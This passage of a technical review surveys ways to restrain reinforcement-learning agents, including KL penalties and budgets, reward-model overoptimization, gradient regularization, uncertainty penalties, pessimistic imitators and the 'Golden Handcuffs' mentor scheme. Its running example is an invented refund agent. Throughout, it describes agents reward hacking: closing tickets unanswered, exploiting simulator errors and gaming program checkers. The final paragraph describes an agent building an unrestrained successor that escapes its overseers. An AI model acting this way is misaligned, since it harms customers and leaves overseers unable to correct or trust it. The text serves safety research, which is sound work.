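A penalty discourages departure from the reference policy but sets no maximum. At λ = 0.1, always using a strategy that the reference policy uses one time in a million carries a penalty of about 1.4 in reward. The penalty appears to work until training finds such a strategy with a larger gain. If the strategy earns 2 more than the agent's present behavior, the penalty no longer prevents the agent from adopting it, whereas a budget would still limit the departure.

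The agent's behavior is also sensitive to the penalty weight λ (usually written β in training papers). The reward changes the odds between two strategies by a factor of exp(reward difference/λ), so halving λ squares this factor. *GARDO* (2025) uses the same relation for image generators. The table shows the effect on the refund agent.

| λ | B | C | D | KL divergence | Simulated reward | True value |
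|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 42.5% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 21.4% | 10.6% | 64% | 6.2 | 1.07 | −0.76 |

Between the last two rows, Strategy D goes from an occasional fault to the agent's usual behavior. The simulated reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal this change. In this example, no value of λ makes the agent noticeably better than the staff, because the penalty that discourages C and D also discourages B.

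The same weight can also have different effects depending on how a program implements the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared ways of estimating the KL penalty and adding it to training, all with a weight of 0.1. A common version that gives biased gradients always did worse than the unbiased versions. The measured divergence is therefore a better guide than the weight.

### How true reward rises and falls with divergence

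Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimization can go before it becomes harmful. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used those scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on these labels and optimized language models against the smaller reward models.

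The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed these formulas:

- Best-of-N sampling: d · (a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at ln d = a/b − 1. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to data up to about 6 nats of divergence, and it correctly predicted the results up to about 10 nats. Training the reward model on more data raised the true score and reduced the decline after the peak.

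A developer can't read a safe budget off these curves, because finding the constants requires the true score. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar result, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues also warn that a very small, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

Adding a KL penalty in these experiments had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. At a given divergence, it increased the score from the imperfect reward model but not the true score. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

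Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results well and had about half the error of a quadratic curve. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a similar failure late in training on mathematics, where the training reward keeps rising while accuracy on new problems collapses.

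### What developers do now

Many developers have weakened or dropped the KL penalty for tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a January report on an open language model, gives a KL weight of 0.1 for the final model. Its successor, described that December in *Olmo 3* (2025), was trained without the penalty, and its divergence from its starting point grew gradually during training.

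The reasons concern performance. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, names DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that left the penalty out and still got strong results. Tests by the Open-Reasoner-Zero project suggested that the penalty was unnecessary in large-scale training and kept responses from growing longer. The survey also lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL, which kept the penalty and reported substantial improvements.

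*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training with and without a KL penalty, starting both runs from a model already trained with a KL weight of 0.001. With the penalty, the model moved rapidly back toward the reference model, and according to the survey its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 set the weight separately for each domain and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. *Planner-R1* (2025) also omitted the penalty when training a planning agent that uses tools.

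These reports measure task performance, so they can't show whether dropping the penalty leads to more reward hacking. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, using requests with a condition that a program can check. One model, asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", and the checker gave it full marks. Other language models rated the quality of this answer 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 9.33 when the same request had no condition.

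Yoon and colleagues trained a small model on such tasks with KL weights from 0 to 0.05.

| Training | Conditions met | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| KL weight 0.001 | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| KL weight 0.05 | 23.0% | 3.98 |
| Corrected reward, KL weight 0.001 | 28.8% | 4.01 |

A stronger penalty prevented the loss of quality but also nearly all of the improvement. The corrected reward in the last row instead uses the reference model to measure how likely an answer is when the request is given without the condition. Answers that meet at least one condition get a bonus if they are about as likely as the reference model's own answers, but no bonus if they are likelier. This upper limit was necessary because rewarding likelihood without it produced long, repetitive text with a quality of 1.91.

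Yoon and colleagues also compared three released Olmo 3 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. All three met more conditions afterward but gave worse answers. They were trained without a KL penalty, but that can't fully explain the decline, since the small model also lost quality with a KL penalty weight of 0.001.

A weak penalty may only delay such failures. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded a model for being certain of its own answers, which eventually made its programs worse. A KL weight of 0.005 slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

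With little or no penalty, other training settings can determine how common a fault becomes. In theory, if a checker only passes or fails answers, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's ratio of wrong to right answers among those that pass. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. At first, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but rose to 16% when all the problems shared one. With the shared wrong answer, tripling the learning rate made the increase 60 percentage points instead of about 3.

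### Resets and gradient regularization

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative to staying close to the starting model. They argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in an answer, such as an extra bracket, changes the score a lot. If true quality changes more smoothly than the score, the score is probably wrong at such a peak.

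Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared size of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This steers training toward flatter regions. It requires a second gradient calculation, which lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

They trained models of two sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program checked the answers in some runs, and a language model judged them in others. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models really solved.

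| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No restraint | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty only reduced performance, which helps explain why developers drop it for such tasks. But when the larger model was trained without the penalty against a judge it could fool, it solved almost nothing by the end, and adding the penalty prevented most of the damage. Training without a penalty may therefore no longer be safe when a developer moves from exact checks to a learned judge or simulator.

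Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current agent. For a 1-billion-parameter model on a summarization task, a large reward model scored the agent's summary above a reference summary 62.2% of the time without resets and 78.1% with them. Resets helped in two of the three other comparisons and made little difference in the third (82.0% with resets, 82.5% without). Lowering the KL weight alone did not match these results, and the researchers attribute the difference to flatter regions that training reaches before each reset.

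However, resets remove the protection against unforeseen strategies. If training finds the best policy in each round, i rounds at weight λ give the same policy as one round at λ/i. Two rounds at 0.1 would therefore give the refund agent the policy in the last row of the earlier λ table, which uses Strategy D on 64% of tickets.

Gradient regularization has a different weakness. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it may favor a flat region where the reward is wrong. Closing tickets unanswered probably falls in such a region, because the ticket counts as closed however the agent words its closing note. Moya and colleagues similarly point out that the size of the gradient measures how sensitive the reward is to changes in the model, not whether the rewarded answers are correct. The method is a serious alternative to the KL penalty for preventing exploitation of an erratic judge, but it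 doesn't limit how common a rare and harmful action can become.

### The loss of useful novelty

Because distance doesn't separate useful departures from harmful ones, a limit that excludes a rare harmful strategy also excludes an equally rare improvement.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether any penalty weight could separate good departures from bad ones. They compared three agents in four small grid environments: a frozen reference agent trained only in a version without the loophole, a hacking agent trained on the flawed reward, and an intended agent trained on the true reward. To pass the test, a weight had to give the intended agent a higher penalized reward than both of the others.

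Write J for an agent's proxy reward and D for its distance from the frozen agent, with subscripts for the frozen, intended and hacking agents. If the hacking agent is farther away than the intended one, a suitable weight must satisfy:

(J_hacking − J_intended)/(D_hacking − D_intended) < λ < (J_intended − J_frozen)/D_intended

The weight must be large enough to outweigh the extra reward from hacking, but small enough that the intended improvement is still worthwhile. Often no weight meets both conditions. The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which some weight did. The distances are between occupancy measures. "Soft" agents choose an action more often the better it is, and "greedy" agents take the best action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise.

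| Environment and loophole | Soft, √χ² | Soft, KL | Greedy, √χ² | Greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving: a button gives points for nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor: a forbidden shortcut is free when nobody watches | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering: a bucket makes all tomatoes look watered | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds: a switch makes worthless rocks score highly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

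Passing this test would not be enough either, because training can also find policies that mix actions. For the refund agent, "always use B" ranks above the staff's behavior, "always use C" and "always use D" for any λ between about 0.058 and 0.078. But at λ = 0.07, the highest-scoring policy uses C on 8% of tickets and D on 15%, and its true value is −0.16.

The results depend on the reference, since an agent would need to depart less from a frozen agent that already behaved more like the intended one. Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no such reference. It predicts how learning from each new experience would change the agent's behavior, and discards experiences that would make that behavior worse according to the agent's current estimates. This method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four environments, but it needs initial data without hacking,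 and it fails if the current estimates already favor the wrong behavior.

The loss of novelty is small for refunds, driving and most office work, where people already know good methods and much of the improvement comes from using them more consistently. It is much larger in mathematical research, algorithm design and the search for new molecules, where holding a proof or a molecule close to past examples would defeat the purpose of finding something new.

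Even there, a loose limit can help, because most unfamiliar candidates are useless. In an artificial task modeled on the design of biological molecules, Prinster and colleagues found that without a cap, the share of proposed sequences that broke the task's constraints soon exceeded 80%. Caps that allowed a share somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the model spent fewer trials on invalid sequences.

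For such tasks, a developer can leave the product unrestricted and restrain the agent's other actions. An agent that searches for proofs could write any proof, provided that a reliable program checks each one, while its use of files, computing time and outside services stays close to that of human researchers. This works only if checking the product is safe and catches everything that matters. A proof checker comes close to this, but a laboratory test of whether a molecule binds to its target does not show whether the molecule is poisonous.

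## Combining closeness, uncertainty and requests for help

A developer can restrain an agent using both closeness to the reference behavior and uncertainty. Some designs do this without a separate term for closeness, because their measure of uncertainty already pulls the agent toward the reference behavior.

### When uncertainty means distance from the data

One way to judge whether to trust a simulator's prediction is to check how close the proposed state and action are to something in the logs. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, built a robot planner on this idea. Write x for a state and action taken together, and xᵢ for the logged examples. Their measure of uncertainty is a smoothed version of the squared distance to the nearest example:

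u(x) = −σ² · ln Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + constant

The width σ controls the smoothing. Now suppose we blur each logged example into a small cloud of width σ, and write p_σ for the resulting probability distribution. Suh and colleagues prove that −σ² · ln p_σ(x) equals u(x) apart from a constant. Subtracting β times the uncertainty is therefore the same as adding a reward for behaving as in the logs:

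maximize Σ [r(x) + βσ² · ln p_σ(x)]

If the reward is zero everywhere, the planner simply imitates the logs.

Suh and colleagues prefer distance from the data to ensemble disagreement for two reasons. Their planner improves a plan by following gradients, and it can get stuck at low points of disagreement that are far from any data. With distance, a developer can also calculate a limit on the simulator's error if they know how quickly that error can change from one place to another. The table shows D4RL scores averaged over three robots.

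| Logs | Imitation | MOPO | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behavior | 4.5 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| Partly trained policy | 56.9 | 29.4 | 47.8 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 71.7 | 43.9 | 91.3 |

The planner did more than imitate, since it scored over four times as much as imitation on the random logs. It also beat MOPO on seven of the nine datasets, although some of that gap comes from using MOPO settings that Lu and colleagues had already improved on. In a physical experiment with about 100 demonstrations of pushing a box, changing only the reward made the planner push the box to three different places, which imitation alone cannot do.

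Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their method discourages extrapolation by construction, even where the simulator would have generalized correctly. This restricts the freedom to extrapolate that Yu and colleagues wanted from uncertainty penalties.

Behavior can be rare in the data without being far from it. The refund company's 100,000 logged tickets include about 9,900 cases of Strategy B and 90 of Strategy C. If the tickets are otherwise alike, both strategies have logged examples close to them, and their uncertainties differ by only σ² · ln 110, or 4.7σ². That difference disappears as the smoothing shrinks. A distance penalty can therefore keep an agent away from behavior that is absent from the logs but do little to prevent harmful behavior that appears in them a few times.

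The same idea works for language models if the developer measures distance between whole responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a short list of numbers, keeping only the information that helps predict human preferences. In this compressed space, responses that exploited the reward lay far from those of the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from. The pattern held for four language models on 15 datasets, with GPT-4 identifying the exploitative responses.

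Miao and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of this distance from the reward. They show that this penalty is equivalent to pessimism about the reward in the compressed space, so it both keeps the model close to reference behavior and accounts for uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won, tied or lost when GPT-4 judged it against models trained with other methods.

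| Opponent | Requests for help | Requests testing harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM, no restraint | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| Standard reward model, KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 45.5 / 37.8 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 33.8 / 14.9 |

The first row shows the effect of the distance penalty alone, which was small for helpfulness and larger for harmlessness. The second row suggests that the KL penalty limited helpfulness much more, presumably because it also penalizes harmless changes of wording.

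Ignoring such changes helps only if the compressed space keeps everything that matters. If the people who compared responses could not see that a customer never heard back, nothing in training rewarded keeping that information. A ticket closed without a reply could then lie very close to one closed properly.

### Adding the two penalties

The simplest combination subtracts both penalties from the reward. From here on, β is the weight on divergence from the reference policy and λ the weight on uncertainty. The best policy under both is:

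π(a) = π₀(a) · exp[(r(a) − λ · u(a)) / β] / Z

The next table applies this to the refund agent. In the last row, a cap of 10 on the probability ratio replaces the KL penalty.

| Restraint | A | B | C | D | KL divergence | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, λ = 0 | 52.3% | 42.5% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| β = 0.1, λ = 1 | 53.0% | 43.1% | 3.9% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| β = 0.05, λ = 0 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 10.6% | 64.4% | 6.2 | −0.76 |
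| β = 0.05, λ = 1 | 8.0% | 48.3% | 43.7% | 0.002% | 3.3 | −3.50 |
| Ratio cap of 10, λ = 0 or 1 | 0 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 2.3 | 0.71 |

At β = 0.05, the uncertainty penalty almost eliminates Strategy D, the form that the simulator wrongly accepts, but the probability of Strategy C rises from 10.6% to 43.7%. Removing D alone would account for a rise to 29.8%. The rest of the increase occurs because the ensemble disagrees less about C than about the honest procedures, so C receives a smaller penalty.

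The average ticket turns out much worse for the company, even though every number a developer would normally watch improves or looks harmless. The agent behaves more like the staff and relies less on predictions the simulator is unsure of.

These numbers are invented, and other numbers would favor the combination. If D were the strategy worth −9 and C were worth 0, adding the uncertainty penalty at β = 0.05 would raise the agent's true value from −5.6 to 0.43. The example does show a risk in tuning β. Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble let them use a much weaker KL penalty, which was safe because the only danger in their setting was error in the reward model. In the example, a developer who halves β from 0.1 to 0.05 because an uncertainty penalty is now in place would raise C's share from 2.9% to 43.7%.

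The cap avoids this problem because C cannot gain what D loses. C stays at 0.9% whatever the uncertainty penalty does to the other strategies. The penalty has no effect under the cap in this example, but in general it would improve the ranking of actions.

### What current systems do

WoVR, Jiang and colleagues' robot training method, uses neither restraint. Its training objective limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities. This steadies training, but many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started.

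WoVR instead tries to keep the simulator accurate for whatever the policy does. It starts some simulated episodes just before points where the robot tends to fail, so that the simulator's errors have less time to build up. Partway through training, it also collects new recordings from the improved policy and retrains the simulator on them. Before this retraining, success in the simulator could keep rising while real success lagged behind, but afterward the two agreed better.

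Jiang and colleagues tested these measures separately on two groups of simulated tasks. The policy had learned from one demonstration per task before reinforcement learning began.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.0% |
| Simulator trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8% |
| Simulator trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 new recordings, no starts near failures | 79.7% |
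| Complete method | 82.5% |

A thousand recordings of the improved policy added 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 points from a thousand more recordings of the original policy. On physical robots, the complete method raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one.

WoVR collects new data from the situations the policy now reaches, which is almost the opposite of using a closeness penalty to keep the policy near existing data. This is a good way to reduce prediction error, but for a strategy like C, new recordings would only confirm that the tickets close.

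Chen and colleagues' HaWMPO combines a detector of bad predictions with a KL penalty toward a reference policy. At the detector's usual weight of 0.3, a simulated success that it rates as completely unreliable still earns 70% of its reward. This is more than a correctly predicted failure earns, so the detector discourages false successes but doesn't rule them out.

The experiments isolate the effect of only the detector. On spatial tasks, its benefit shrank from 11.6 points after 80 training steps to 8.0 after 200. On goal-based tasks, where the usual weight hurt performance, a weight of 1 raised success to 66.2%, from 64.0% without the detector. Chen and colleagues don't report the KL penalty's weight or a run without the penalty, so their results don't show how much staying close to the reference behavior contributed.

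Dreamer 4 is an agent that uses a simulator and a model of human play. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes it as the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft purely from recorded data. It did much better than an earlier offline agent from OpenAI while using a hundredth of the data.

The recordings in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* were 2,500 hours of play by paid contractors. The agent then practiced in the learned simulator with a "behavioral prior", which keeps its policy close to a model of recorded behavior. Closeness is thus part of the training objective in one of the most successful examples of training inside a simulator.

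In the published comparisons, practice in the simulator made the policy more reliable and faster than imitation did, even when the imitator used the simulator's internal representations. These comparisons do not measure the effect of the prior.

All three projects measure success by task completion, so a robot that knocked over a glass while putting the tissue in the box would normally still count as successful. Their results therefore show which methods work despite simulator error, but provide little evidence about harms that the reward omits.

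### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

An agent can also use uncertainty to decide when to stop and ask a person. Cohen and colleagues recommend this to remedy their negative result, in which an agent stays close to an imitator but not to the person. They replace the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in 2022.

Instead of averaging the predictions of many models of the person, the pessimistic imitator works as follows:

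1. Rank the models by how probable they are, given the data.
2. Keep each model whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These lowest values usually add up to less than 1. Use the remaining probability to ask the person for help.

Suppose a new type of refund ticket arrives, and there are three plausible accounts of how the staff would handle it, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

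| Prediction | A | B | C | D | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff follow their usual habits (70%) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% | – |
| Staff take more care (20%) | 60% | 39.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% | – |
| Staff leave most unanswered (10%) | 5% | 5% | 89.99% | 0.01% | – |
| Ordinary imitator | 75.5% | 15.4% | 9.1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 89.9% |

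If an agent may take any action up to ten times as often as the ordinary imitator does, it could use C on up to 91% of these tickets. With the pessimistic imitator, the limit is 0.9%. The agent will ask for help often at first. If the staff handle the first such ticket in the usual way, the third account becomes too improbable to keep, and the rate of asking for help falls to 30%.

The proof that closeness now carries over to the person takes one line. Write μ for the person's true behavior and ν for the pessimistic imitator. If μ is among the kept models, then ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action, because ν takes the minimum. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so:

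KL(π ‖ ν) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/ν(a)] ≥ Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/μ(a)] = KL(π ‖ μ)

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never take some action, the imitator gives it probability zero, so any finite limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator rules that action out.

Acting without asking for help also uses up the KL budget. If the pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to m, an agent that never asks has a divergence of at least ln(1/m). This minimum is 2.3 nats for the first ticket of the new type and 0.36 nats after the staff have shown how to handle it. An agent with a small budget therefore has to ask for help with most unfamiliar tickets.

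The argument requires the true model of the person to stay among the models the imitator keeps. Cohen and colleagues show that it stays there forever, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is below δ times the true model's starting probability. If that starting probability is one in a million and the developer accepts a 1% risk of losing the true model, α must be below one in 100 million. The imitator then has to keep many improbable models, any of which can trigger a request for help.

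The known limit on requests is that the cubed probability of asking for help, summed over all time steps, is finite. The probability must shrink toward zero, but the total number of requests can still grow without bound. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the condition and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They think an ensemble of imitators may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every plausible account of the person's behavior. Fine-tuning several copies of one base model would be a poor way to meet that condition because the copies tend to share mistakes.

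This design applies pessimism to predictions of the person's behavior, not to the simulator. For ordinary refund tickets, all plausible models put the staff's use of C at about 0.09%, so the imitator has no reason to ask for help. The only protection is then the limit on departure from the reference behavior.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies pessimism to the environment instead, and does not penalize its agent for departing from a reference policy. The agent has one or more mentors, which can be people or trusted programs. Real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent's models of the world allow rewards as low as −L, for some large L. An agent that has learned to expect rewards near 1 therefore has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose.

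At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It estimates the value of its best plan, averaged over all the models of the world that it considers possible. Value here is a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between −L and 1.
2. If the value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. Otherwise, with a probability that shrinks over time, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer stretch. This lets the agent learn from good strategies that it would not have tried.
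4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward.

The threshold in step 2 makes the agent very sensitive to small risks. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1) · p, which reaches −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in a mentor.

The agent sees such a chance in any unprecedented event, for the same reason that the Bayesian imitator left room for bad behavior. Its models include every computable environment, so for any new event, some program matches the best model until the event occurs and then gives a reward of −L forever. The simpler the event, the more weight this program has. Leaving unprecedented possibilities open undermined closeness to an imitator as a safety measure, but it is a safeguard here because the possibility left open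 is a terrible reward.

Ebtekar and Cohen turn this into a guarantee. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes an event, and let c be a fixed constant. If

L ≥ 2^(K + c)

then the agent never causes the event by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the required L, so the guarantee covers simple events first. If L is larger than necessary, a single precedent is not enough. The agent can cause the event for the nth time only if:

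n · [log₂(n + 1)]² > L / 2^(K + c)

When L is a thousand times the minimum, the agent can't choose the event itself until it has already happened 36 times.

According to the capability result, over the first T steps, the number at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than the best mentor's grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the share of such steps shrinks toward zero. The agent may also do better than every mentor, since it chooses most of its actions to maximize reward.

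The number of times a mentor has to step in for safety also has a limit, L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the weight the agent initially gave to the true environment. If L is a million, γ is 0.99, and describing the true environment takes 1,000 bits, the limit is about 69 billion steps.

Learning from mentors is also slow. Under the schedule used in the proof, again with γ = 0.99, a mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps. Both results describe behavior in the very long run.

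### Uncertainty that acts like closeness

How much an uncertainty penalty differs from a closeness penalty depends on the model. Golden Handcuffs relies entirely on uncertainty, yet it keeps the agent from simple actions that its mentors have never taken. An open-minded model always has some uncertainty about what follows an unprecedented event, so penalizing uncertainty discourages much of what a closeness penalty would.

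The refund company's ensemble is not open-minded in this sense, because none of its members allows for a disaster after the hundredth unanswered ticket in a row. The reward formula is also fixed across the ensemble, while the models in Golden Handcuffs include worlds in which the reward suddenly collapses.

Whether Golden Handcuffs would stop Strategy C depends on what counts as an event. The logs contain about 90 tickets that were closed unanswered, so if the mentors' record includes those tickets, the agent may be free to close another one that way. But leaving more than half of a day's tickets unanswered has never happened, and a very short program can recognize it. With a large enough L, a mentor would take over before the agent left that many unanswered.

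By the same reasoning, the agent could not make the improvement the company wants until a mentor had made it first. Staff use the thorough procedure on about a tenth of tickets, so using it on more than half of a day's tickets would also be unprecedented. A KL penalty, by contrast, is much larger for making C common than for making B common. Golden Handcuffs depends mainly on whether something has happened before, so a simple, harmless novelty can be as hard to reach as a simple, harmful one.

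Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may be unable to reach an outcome that requires abilities no mentor has. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that those mentors are safe. Cohen and colleagues similarly describe the pessimistic imitator as a way to perform somewhat above the human level, but not to reach the best performance an AI system could achieve.

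A mentor's safety is hard to guarantee because the mentor takes over in whatever situation the agent has created, possibly one the mentor would never have entered. For example, a clerk who handles single tickets well may not know what to do with a half-finished change to the payment system.

Golden Handcuffs can't be computed exactly either. A 2020 design by Cohen and Hutter is computable if it covers only events that a program can recognize quickly, but it is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks are close enough to the ideal for developers to train similar pessimism into them. They have no experimental results yet, and a network that generalizes confidently from its data would lack the uncertainty that the guarantee depends on.

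The agent has less reason to resist a handover than one might expect, because it plans as if it would never have to yield to a mentor. But it could build a successor without the same restraint. The guarantee would rule this out if no mentor had ever built an agent, but programmers routinely build them. A mentor who took over from the original agent might have no way to stop the successor.
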